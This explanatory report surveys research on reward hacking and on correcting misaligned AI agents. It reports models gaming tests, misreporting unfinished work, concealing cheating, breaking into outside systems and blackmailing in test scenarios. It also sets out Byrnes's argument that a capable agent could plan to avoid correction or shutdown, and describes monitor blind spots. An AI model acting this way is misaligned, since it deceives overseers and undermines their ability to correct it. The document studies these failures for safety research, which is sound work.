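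The group used these problems to teach models to cheat, fine-tuning them on 371 examples of 13 exploit types, then tested them on the 13 types they had not seen. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35 percent. Without being asked, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25 percent of the problems and Qwen fewer than 5 percent. Both models became better at finding unfamiliar exploits, but only GPT-OSS became much more inclined to use them.

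How far training about cheating generalises therefore depends on the model as well as the training. EleutherAI never trained a model to avoid exploits, so the experiment does not show that training against 13 types of exploit would prevent the other 13. The fine-tuning also mostly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when asked.

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) comes closer to the test developers need. It covers three domains: gaming the tests on coding problems, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and length bias (scoring higher by writing more). One model, the Hacker, learns to exploit the reward, and another, the Auditor, learns to recognise exploits.

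A Hacker trained in one domain also cheated more in the other. Training only on coding problems raised its rate of sycophancy from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training only on sycophancy raised the rate at which it gamed code tests from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. The remedy transferred less well. Applying the whole method to sycophancy alone reduced the gaming of code tests from 61.3 to 48.2 percent, so nearly four fifths of it remained.

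Detection had a similar limit. The researchers measured the chance that an Auditor rates a random exploit as more suspicious than a random legitimate answer, which is 50 percent for an Auditor that guesses. Auditors trained on either sycophancy or length bias scored 75 to 77 percent on the other. When either the training or the test involved code, they scored only 55 to 62 percent. One Auditor can therefore detect several related failures, but developers who relied on it to catch every kind would miss much of the cheating on code.

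### Patching Go programs

Go programs have a longer record of patches and new failures. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) introduced an adversary trained purely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. Amateurs could beat the adversary, but it won 97 percent of its games against KataGo by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. People had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, no one had exploited this weakness before.

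Such a fault should be easy to repair in Go, because the rules define winning exactly and an attacker can make only legal moves. Human players can learn to defend against the ring attack from a short explanation. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences and trained new attackers against each.

KataGo's developer had already tried the simplest defence, starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions like those in the attack. This worked against the original attacker. For the second defence, the researchers ran nine rounds in which they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. For the third, they replaced the program's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design had caused the weakness.

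The table shows how often new attackers won. The search column gives the number of search steps (visits) the defending program performed before each move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is superhuman with 64 or more visits.

| Defence | New attack | Search (visits) | Attacker's wins (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known positions (December 2023) | Gets KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91 |
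| Practice on known positions (December 2023) | Variant of the ring | 4,096 | 65 |
| Practice on known positions (May 2024) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Attacker trained separately | 512 | 81 |
| Different kind of network | Variant of the ring | 65,536 | 78 |

Most of the successful attacks still used a ring. The rings differed in size, position or the stones inside them, and people found them all about equally easy to handle. KataGo had learned to defend against particular rings without learning the general idea, even though its training contained many examples. In the nine-round experiment, each new version of the program quickly learned to beat the attacker it trained against more than 95 percent of the time, so testing it only on known attacks would have made the patch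 look successful.

The defences made attacks harder. The separately trained attacker won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096. But training an attacker still took much less computing power than building the program it beat. This attacker used less than 5 percent as much, and the last attacker in the series used 26 percent.

Tseng and colleagues think that training a Go program against enough attacks may defend it fully. The main obstacle in their experiment was finding attacks, which took 18 times as much computing power as learning to defend against them. They suggest developing faster ways to generate varied attacks, or training methods that maintain many different opponents.

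These results measure the worst case, since each attacker could query the program's network and train against it for as long as it needed. Ordinary opponents do not do that, but a reinforcement learning agent does something similar to its grader. The results therefore suggest that any learned judge or monitor may remain exploitable if developers repair it one exploit at a time.

### How cheating leads to other misbehaviour

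A developer might also not foresee that an agent that learns to cheat on tests may begin to misbehave where there are no tests. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, investigated this in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). In a realistic version of the company's reinforcement learning process, models learned to exploit coding tasks. The cheating spread to deception and sabotage, as The Decoder describes in *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*.

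In what researchers call emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in many other ways that the training never rewarded. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with bad character, so a model that learns to cheat also takes on other traits associated with bad character.

They also tried to repair the models with ordinary safety training, which used human feedback on chat-like conversations. According to a summary in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), the misbehaviour disappeared from tests that resembled chats, but up to 70 percent of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent, a situation the training had not covered.

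Anthropic's researchers followed this up in 2026 by training a model, Hacker-Opus, to reward hack. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that the model joined in every simulated version of recent incidents in which AI models had broken into outside computer systems, while a copy from before the reward-hacking training never did. The researchers tentatively conclude that reward hacking in training may have contributed to the real incidents. They also found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that Hacker-Opus was misaligned.

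These findings strengthen the case for patching training environments, because closing an exploit may also prevent seemingly unrelated misbehaviour. They also mean that developers cannot judge an exploit's harm only by the training it wastes. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) argues that lasting progress requires understanding how misalignment arises, as well as what happened in each incident.

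### Permission to cheat

In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried the far simpler fix of telling an agent not to cheat. It reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* that asking OpenAI's o3 to solve a task in the intended way had little effect. This was one model from early 2025, and newer models may follow such instructions better.

Prohibitions can backfire if they are present during training. The Decoder reports that in the production study, prompts that strictly warned against reward hacking led to much more misalignment, while prompts that encouraged it led to much less. This is plausible because rewarding an exploit that the prompt forbids also reinforces breaking the rules, whereas rewarding a permitted exploit does not.

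Developers call the second approach inoculation prompting. During training, they tell the model in its instructions that the exploit is acceptable, then remove that statement when people use the model. In an example prompt from *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), developers tell the model that some training environments may be vulnerable and that they want to test them, and ask it to reward hack whenever it can because doing so is helpful in this case.

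Inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 percent in the production study, and Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has begun using it to train Claude. It is meant to keep cheating on training tasks from leading to other misbehaviour. The model can still exploit those tasks, so they still fail to teach the intended skill. Inoculation is more general than most patches because one statement can cover exploits that nobody has found yet.

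*Countdown-Code* (2026) tested inoculation on two small models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Both used the available exploit nearly 100 percent of the time in training, but almost never did so after the researchers removed the inoculation instruction. The result shows that a model can keep cheating separate from its normal behaviour, but this depends on the model correctly interpreting the absence of one sentence. The way developers grant permission also seems to matter, since *Shallow Beliefs* finds that training a model on synthetic documents does not inoculate it against the misalignment that reward hacking causes.

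### Misbehaviour that depends on context

Dubiński and colleagues suspected that some apparent fixes only hide a model's misbehaviour until a prompt resembles its training data. They call this conditional misalignment. They fine-tuned models on bad examples, applied a fix, and then asked eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, both with and without cues from the training data.

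One remedy was to dilute the bad examples with good ones. When 90 percent of the training data was insecure computer code and the rest was helpful conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 percent of ordinary questions unrelated to programming. When the researchers told it to format its answers as Python code, the rate was 25 percent. Even when only 20 percent of the training data was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3 percent of the time with the formatting instruction.

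Training GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful conversations worked better. Misaligned answers became very rare, though they were still about ten times as common with the formatting instruction (0.41 percent) as without it. A developer who tested only ordinary questions would have missed most of the remaining risk.

Inoculation prompts can trigger the behaviour they are meant to prevent. In one experiment, researchers trained GPT-4.1 on innocuous answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, with an instruction to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When tested without that instruction, the inoculated models almost never identified themselves as Hitler, while models without inoculation did so 31 percent of the time. With the instruction, the inoculated models did so nearly every time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the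 persona back in many answers. Results varied a lot between training runs, and a different inoculation prompt produced a much narrower trigger.

The production study's version of inoculation differs from these experiments in ways that probably help. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own attempts, whereas many of these models learned from answers that another model had written. To test whether this matters, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, under a prompt that asked for them. They then asked the unrelated questions with the same prompt in front. The model gave misaligned answers 21.6 percent of the time if it had learned from another model's responses, and 11.6 percent if it had learned from its own. Prompts that only resembled the original had no effect on the model that had learned from its own responses.

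In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, training on answers that included written reasoning also lowered the rate under the original prompt, from 18.4 to 3.1 percent. When the researchers removed the reasoning and kept only its empty markers, the rate still fell to 6.3 percent, so the reasoning itself accounts for only part of the improvement.

Dubiński and colleagues did not use reinforcement learning, so their figures do not show how much conditional misalignment remains in commercial models after inoculation. Their results still show that a held-out test should vary the context as well as the exploit, which is difficult because testers may not know which cues matter. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers a partial remedy by combining inoculation with self-report examples spread through the training data. This made misalignment less likely to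 carry over from the inoculation prompt to related prompts.

### Agents that aim to please the grader

An agent might also respond correctly to every patch because it has learned to do whatever earns reward from the grader, meaning any process that scores its work. Such an agent behaves well wherever it believes good behaviour earns reward, so a new patch teaches it about the grader without changing its aim. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because an agent that wants to do what its developers intend will behave identically whenever the grader rewards what they intend.

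Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether models follow the grader or the developer by changing what the models believed each prefers. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one style of code and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style its documents say the grader prefers, the model is following the grader.

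The documents had to set the two parties against each other. In early trials that described only one party's preference, models assumed that others shared it, so a model trying to please its users could look like one trying to please the grader. The researchers measured the difference between the copies as

logit *R*₁ − logit *R*₂,

where *R*₁ is how often a model shows a behaviour when it believes the grader prefers it, *R*₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader prefers the opposite, and logit *R* is the natural logarithm of *R*/(1 − *R*). A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. Logits allow a fairer comparison between behaviours that are normally rare and ones that are normally common.

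The researchers applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run aimed only at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the models' tendency to side with the grader rose during the run. Which side they took in conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leadership, changed much less, so it is unlikely that the later versions had simply become better at absorbing the documents.

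In a second experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards finishing (%) | Broke promise, believing the grader rewards honesty (%) | Difference in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 | 24 | 0.7 |
| Late in training | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

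In a test where it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the late version would have been more honest than the early one. But its honesty depended far more on that belief, so it was less likely to stay honest when it expected nobody to check.

Reward hacking seems to encourage this disposition. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained two models to cheat on coding tests. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version. In one coding evaluation, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the exploits these models had learned, so the training had apparently taught them something broader than those exploits.

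In most tests where the researchers had trained a model to please a particular party, the method correctly identified that party. The main exception was a model trained to please users, which still leaned towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from a single run, and the increase was weaker on some tasks. Fine-tuning on invented documents may also change a model in unintended ways.

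If more agents turn out to be reward-seekers, testing them on held-out exploits will not be enough, because a capable agent can guess that an unfamiliar exploit is also forbidden. Penalising detected misbehaviour can also make the remaining misbehaviour harder to detect.

### Teaching reasons

Developers can try to teach the principle directly. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its model Claude, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends Claude to have. Anthropic says the previous constitution was a list of standalone principles. The new one gives reasons for most of what it asks and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Claude uses the document to generate training data, including conversations where the constitution applies and rankings of possible answers.

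The argument for giving an agent reasons rather than only rules is that it can apply them to cases no rule mentions. For example, a ban on editing test files does not cover using a leaked answer key, but an explanation that the tests exist to find out whether the code works covers both. However, people can check whether an agent has followed a rule, and a clear rule is harder for the agent to argue around.

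Anthropic has measured part of this difference. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models in fictional situations where an AI agent could protect itself or reach its goal by doing something plainly wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22 percent of tests. The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI refusing to misbehave in similar situations, which lowered the rate only to 15 percent.

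The researchers then produced new examples in which the AI also discussed its values and the ethics of the situation. They generated these by instructing a model to reason this way, then removed the instructions before training. The AI made the right choice in both sets, but the second set lowered the rate to about 3 percent. A larger version of the second set, with about 85 million tokens (pieces of text), lowered it to about 1 percent.

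In the most informative data set, users described their own ethical dilemmas and the AI gave them careful advice, so the AI itself faced no temptations. With only 3 million tokens, this training also lowered the rate to about 1 percent, and the model did better on a broader assessment of misbehaviour than models trained on the near-copies of the test. The result depended on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the rate was 19 percent.

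Advising a user is so different from being tempted that this amounts to a held-out test, and the principle carried over. Training on the near-copies was less reliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on such examples and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the newer methods.

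Training on documents can also teach principles. The researchers trained a model on texts about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, and the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that the documents a model trains on first can determine what it learns from later examples. Two models with identical fine-tuning adopted different values because they had first trained on documents about different specifications of how a model should behave.

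None of these experiments directly compares teaching reasons with teaching a list of prohibitions. Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with and without explanations, and the explained examples may have been better in other ways. They also do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it. If an exploit keeps earning reward, training keeps reinforcing it, even if the model was trained on material about honesty. Teaching principles therefore complements environment hardening but cannot replace it.

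A broad set of tests can still miss severe misalignment. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as in the incidents where Claude models broke into outside systems. Newer models behaved better in its tests, and the company attributes this to updated training environments, with some supporting evidence. It has since added tests for the behaviour seen in the incidents, including a hacking exercise with no permitted solution. These tests will show whether the same failure returns, but finding a different one will require situations unlike those in training or the existing tests.

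## Whether repeated correction still works on more capable agents

An agent's developers can still notice and correct a failure that no test predicted. Most of the fixes described so far came about this way. Steven Byrnes, who researches the alignment of reinforcement learning agents, argues in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that correction will keep working for a while and then fail irreversibly.

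### The usual debugging loop

Byrnes uses "the usual agent debugging loop" to mean training an agent, switching it off if it misbehaves, changing the reward or the environment, and trying again. Byrnes thinks this is a great approach for today's agents.

Repeated correction works only if developers can see that something is wrong and can change the agent. The boat in the lagoon met both conditions, because its programmers could see that it was on fire and it had no way to stop them from changing it. A much better planner might not meet them. Good planning includes preparing for what could go wrong, as when someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed brings lunch. If programmers tend to shut down or edit agents that behave in certain ways, an agent with a goal they would reject can plan for this in the same way. It only has to predict correctly that it will achieve less of its goal if they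 change it, and it doesn't need to fear death or dislike its programmers. Its best plan may be to avoid giving them a reason to intervene until they no longer can.

The reward may not correct a more capable agent in time. The kind of agent Byrnes discusses chooses between plans using a learned value function, which estimates how good each plan is. The reward corrects that estimate only after the agent has carried out the plan, which is too late if the plan was to rewrite the reward function. Byrnes compares this to people who refuse an addictive drug. Taking it would feel good, but they judge it a bad plan in advance, so they never experience the reward that would change their minds. Some people with alcoholism take a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function to protect an existing goal.

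If Byrnes is right, a long record of successful corrections is weak evidence that the next one will succeed. Correction would work every time as agents became more impressive and more profitable, until they could plan well enough that it stopped working. Yudkowsky's story about the AI that makes people happy involves a long series of bad patches, but Byrnes's argument requires only one bad goal that survives until the agent reaches that level of planning.

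### Testing the premises

The argument requires three things to be true of one agent at the same time:

- It plans far enough ahead for a later correction to make a difference to its plans.
- It has a goal that its designers would reject.
- It knows that they may correct it, and roughly what would make them do so.

METR (2026) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, about half the time, software tasks that take a skilled person 11 hours, though METR did not regard the figure as robust. Byrnes's argument depends on agents having goals that extend beyond their current task, and measurements of task length do not show whether they do. An agent whose goal ends with the current task loses nothing if its developers retrain it next week.

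Training can produce goals that designers reject. The CoinRun agent ran past the coin, and o3 increasingly favoured the grader's preferences as its training went on. Still, a habit of taking shortcuts is very different from a stable goal that an agent would plan to protect. Byrnes concedes that apparent kindness in a present-day language model is some evidence of real kindness, because the model takes most of its behaviour from human writing. But Byrnes expects any kindness in agents that learn mostly from their own experience to be an act, unless somebody invents a reward function that makes them care about people for their own sake. Language models may be becoming more like these agents as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, and Byrnes sees small but increasing amounts of "sociopathic behavior" in models trained this way.

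There is more direct evidence that agents are aware of correction. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about its evaluation environment, and the incidents OpenAI shared with METR included attempts to conceal misbehaviour. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* adds that Apollo Research found the model mentioned being in a test far less often than GPT-5.5 had. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them without mentioning it.

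METR judges that limited capability still does more than alignment to prevent a catastrophic loss of control, but expects alignment to matter more as models improve. Even if all three premises eventually hold, they may become true gradually. Byrnes expects a rather sharp change, but an agent slightly too weak to avoid correction might try and fail, which would warn its developers. An agent that judged its chances well enough to wait would give them no such warning. Research on corrigibility assumes planning and awareness, and tries to remove the agent's reason to resist.

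### What repeated fixing leaves behind

Correction can also become less effective without any planning by the agent. In its research agenda *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, the UK's AI Security Institute considers what happens when developers fix one hackable training environment after another. They fix the exploits they notice, which tend to be easy to spot, so a growing share of the remaining exploits are hard to spot. The institute asks whether a theory could describe this process and whether the resulting models will develop increasingly complex exploits. It lists this as an open question and knows of no earlier work on it.

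Suppose, for illustration, that an environment contains 60 obvious exploits, 30 moderate ones and 10 subtle ones. In each round, developers catch and fix 95 percent of the remaining obvious exploits, 50 percent of the moderate ones and 5 percent of the subtle ones. If there are initially *N* exploits of one kind and developers fix a share *p* of those remaining in each round, *N*(1 − *p*)ⁿ are left after *n* rounds.

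| | Obvious | Moderate | Subtle | Total | Subtle share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 30 | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| After one round | 3 | 15 | 9.5 | 27.5 | 35 |
| After two rounds | 0.15 | 7.5 | 9.03 | 16.68 | 54 |
| After three rounds | 0.01 | 3.75 | 8.57 | 12.33 | 70 |

After three rounds, about 12 exploits remain, and about 70 percent of them are subtle. The total has fallen by almost nine tenths, so the developers were right to fix what they could. But the subtle exploits have hardly declined, and at this rate it would take about 14 rounds to halve them. The developers would get the wrong impression from their own records, which show about 73 fixes in the first round, 11 in the second and 4 in the third, as if the work were nearly finished.

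The example assumes that the agent stays the same. If it became more capable and found one new subtle exploit after every round, the number of subtle exploits would rise towards 20 instead of falling, because developers catch only one in twenty each round. The number of exploits is also a poor guide to how often an agent uses them, as Beigi and colleagues found when they closed two of the three kinds of exploit.

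Catch rates vary with difficulty in practice. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests on programming tasks so that they contradicted the written instructions. A model could pass only by violating the instructions, so the researchers knew that a monitor should flag every pass. Language model monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on short problems but only 42 to 65 percent in larger software projects. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) found a language model judge highly effective in unambiguous cases.

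Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable alternative. When AISI asked models about their attempts to cheat, the models did not consistently admit to the attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some of the models may have misunderstood the rules.

Some common failures are easy to miss because the finished work looks fine. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn’t do*, asked 12 agents to review collections of files, then compared the agents' reports with records of which files they had opened. In two thirds of the runs the agent left some files unopened, and in about four fifths of those runs it did not tell the user. Agents missed planted defects almost twice as often in runs with misleading reports as in runs where they covered every file. Nobody has shown that earlier rounds of correction led to this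 failure, but correcting only the failures people notice would leave this kind in place.

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) found that pressure against cheating can change the form cheating takes. The experiment tested 22 models on a cybersecurity benchmark, where 37.1 percent of passes involved cheating. The strictest warning lowered the overall rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. The remaining cheating shifted from web searches for solutions towards probing the evaluation's infrastructure, and the warnings increased cheating in four models. The models received instructions rather than further training, so this is only indirect evidence about what repeated training would do.

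Among agents that share their work, catching an exploit may not stop other agents from copying it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, some of which varied only the label on a teammate's cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most also copied one labelled as rejected. Of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on new problems, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. Developers would probably have to delete a caught exploit from the shared record, because other agents can still copy it when it is labelled as rejected.

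### Whether newer models cheat more

If correction were already becoming less effective as models grow more capable, newer and stronger models should cheat more. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, found that studies disagree about whether they do. One reason is that the studies count different things as cheating.

Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the strongest model they tested, cheated on 76 percent of the software tasks in which they had changed one expected result. The newer Claude models were an exception and cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark measures how models behave when they cannot pass the tests honestly, and that behaviour depends heavily on their other options. On tasks with two contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54 to 9 percent when it could stop and ask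 for a person to intervene.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend. It gave agents 30 programming tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an entire operating system kernel. Visible tests checked each feature separately, hidden tests checked whether the features worked together, and the paper defines reward hacking as the difference between the two pass rates. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests. The difference was smaller for stronger models, though it did not reach zero for any of them.

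This definition doesn't account for why the hidden tests failed. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs, which was clearly an exploit, but others built features that didn't work together. A stronger model could narrow the gap just by being a better programmer. Longer tasks widened the gap, in line with Thaman's finding on harder tasks. For every tenfold increase in code length, the gap at the 90th percentile of runs grew by about 27 percentage points. Developers who give stronger models longer tasks may therefore see no improvement.

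*Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Naman Jain of the coding tool company Cursor, measures how much models benefit from looking up published fixes. A language model auditor classified 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts on SWE-bench Pro as having retrieved the known fix. When Cursor restricted web access and removed the project's history, the model's score dropped from 87.1 to 73.0 percent. If both figures are accurate, the model didn't need the fix for about three quarters of the tasks where it retrieved one. The same restrictions lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by less than one point. Jain counts looking up the fix as reward hacking because it defeats the purpose of the benchmark, but a programmer at work might reasonably do the same.

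METR counts an attempt as cheating if the agent exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task disallows. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. The estimate is 11 hours if those attempts count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Rogero also cites an earlier METR report from 2026, in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80 percent of its attempts on an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The same model gained almost nothing from published fixes in Jain's comparison. A model's rate of cheating on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor predictor of its rate on another.

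Two further sources each give cheating rates for several models under a single definition. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports on AISI's cybersecurity tests, where cheating means any shortcut that goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that involve ordinary tasks, and it defines cheating broadly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a file another team was still using.

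The table compares earlier and later models from the same developer. The first measure comes from Jain's tests on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark, with each model at its highest setting.

| Measure | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost without published fixes | Claude Opus 4.6: 0.3 | Claude Opus 4.8: 9.1 |
| Points lost without published fixes | GPT-5.4: 3.8 | GPT-5.5: 3.4 |
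| Cheating in cybersecurity tests (% of runs) | GPT-5.4: 14.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6 |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks (% of runs) | Claude Opus 5: 14.1 | Claude Opus 5.5: 4.1 |
| Cheating on ordinary tasks (% of runs) | Gemini 3.8 Flash: 62.8 | Gemini 4 models: 8.0 to 19.5 |

Only one of these comparisons shows a clear rise. The cybersecurity tests included 475 runs per model, too few to distinguish 14.1 percent from 12.6 percent. The two large falls are in Gray Swan's results, which have wide margins of error (1.2 to 7.8 percent for Claude Opus 5.5). Google uses the name Flash for smaller, faster models, so the Gemini models compared may not be equivalent.

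The results fit AISI's conclusion, quoted in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, that how a model cheats depends substantially on how developers train it, as well as on its raw capability. They do not support a simple rule that more capable agents cheat more.

### The case for continuing to correct

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect correction to keep working. In a passage Byrnes quotes from their *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, they propose a reward function that adapts to users' feedback in order to "identify and correct any misalignment" as the agent learns. This works only if users can recognise bad results and the agent does not interfere with their feedback. Byrnes doubts that either condition will hold for a sufficiently capable agent.

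Experience so far supports Silver and Sutton, as Byrnes accepts. Many failures have been easy to see early on. Adams, Patankar and Martin, in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, describe a training run at the AI company Poolside in which a model's score on SWE-bench Pro jumped by 20 percent over a weekend. Other benchmarks showed no such gain, so the team suspected reward hacking. The agent had access to the project's later history, a problem the team easily found and fixed. But developers do not always notice so quickly. Rogero describes a case at OpenAI in which models in training misused an internal system for over two months before a crash revealed it, then found another way to misuse it within days of the patch.

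Developers also learn from each generation of models how to prepare for the next. Jain notes that after agents copied fixes from later project history in SWE-bench, its maintainers removed that history. The falls in Gray Swan's results may also reflect what developers learned from their earlier models, though the tests do not isolate the cause.

Stronger models also help people look for exploits. Rajan's newer attacker hacked far more tasks than the older one, and developers can run such an attacker before training begins. If this raised the catch rate for subtle exploits in the worked example from 5 to 30 percent, 3.4 of the 10 subtle exploits would remain after three rounds, instead of 8.6. Whether repeated correction still works therefore depends largely on whether detection improves faster than agents find exploits that the detectors miss.

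METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's failures were so overt. OpenAI had caught and reported cheating and concealment, which suggested to METR that the company would also catch something worse. METR gave some of the credit to OpenAI's extensive internal monitoring and to its practice of not training against the model's written reasoning, since such training could teach a model to hide its intentions.

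But METR added that it might worry more if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model could have learned to avoid detection. In Gray Swan's tests, OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in only 0.8 percent of runs. OpenAI's corrections may well have worked, but the rate could be just as low if the model had merely learned what testers look for. METR thinks outside evaluators cannot tell which happened from an ordinary test before release, and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to do so.

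## Learning the intended objective

One of OpenAI's suggestions for the boat race was to let people rate the agent's attempts. This is one of several general solutions in which the system infers the objective from what people say and do, instead of being given a fixed reward. If the inference were good enough, designers would not have to anticipate individual cases such as the lagoon, the vase or the leaked answers.

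### Reward modelling

The most widely used method of this kind is reward modelling, which Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, proposed as a route to agents that do what their users intend. In its common form, training repeats four steps:

1. The agent makes several attempts at a task, and a person looks at pairs of attempts and picks the better one in each.
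2. A neural network called the reward model learns to give the preferred attempts higher scores.
3. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains the agent to earn high scores from the reward model.
4. The person compares attempts by the newly trained agent, and the reward model learns from these too.

Step 2 usually uses the same formula as the reward-repair algorithm described earlier. Suppose the reward model scores attempt A at 1 and attempt B at 1.5, but the person prefers A. The model gave that answer a probability of 1/(1 + *e*^0.5), or about 38 percent. Training increases the probability the model assigns to the person's answers, so it raises A's score relative to B's.

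The person has to recognise a good result but does not have to know how to produce one. Leike and colleagues assume that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than achieving it. They aim to solve a whole class of problems at once. People disapprove of broken vases and disabled off switches, so an accurate model of what they approve of would penalise both. If acceptable behaviour is possible at all, a reward function that does this must exist, because a designer could in theory reward the agent only when its entire history is acceptable. Leike and colleagues leave open whether a network can learn such a function from a practical number of comparisons.

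Step 4 is essential. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The agent's score from the reward model kept rising while its actual game score fell sharply. New comparisons can close such loopholes, but only case by case. The theorem on hackable proxies also applies to a learned reward that is only slightly wrong. Leike and colleagues call reward gaming possibly the greatest weakness of their approach.

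### When the agent knows more than its judge

Christiano pointed out that this kind of training requires an evaluator more capable than the agent, or more precisely, one that knows more than the agent about whether an action is good. The agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict is then also its best guess about how good the action really is, so it gains nothing by aiming for the verdict alone.

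Even a cleverer evaluator may not meet this condition. In the story-writing example from Taylor's talk, the system has information about whether it has plagiarised, but an evaluator would have to check every existing story to be sure. Christiano proposes showing the evaluator how the agent arrived at its action, or training the agent to explain it. But a helpful explanation will sometimes lower the agent's score, so rewarding good stories discourages honest explanations. Developers would need another way to train the agent to give them.

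Learning from demonstrations does not avoid the problem. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers what reward someone is maximising from how they perform a task. If an expert always builds a perfect block tower quickly, the demonstrations contain no evidence about whether a clumsier agent should sacrifice height or stability. An agent trained on the inferred reward may also exploit its errors, as it could with any other method of judging its behaviour.

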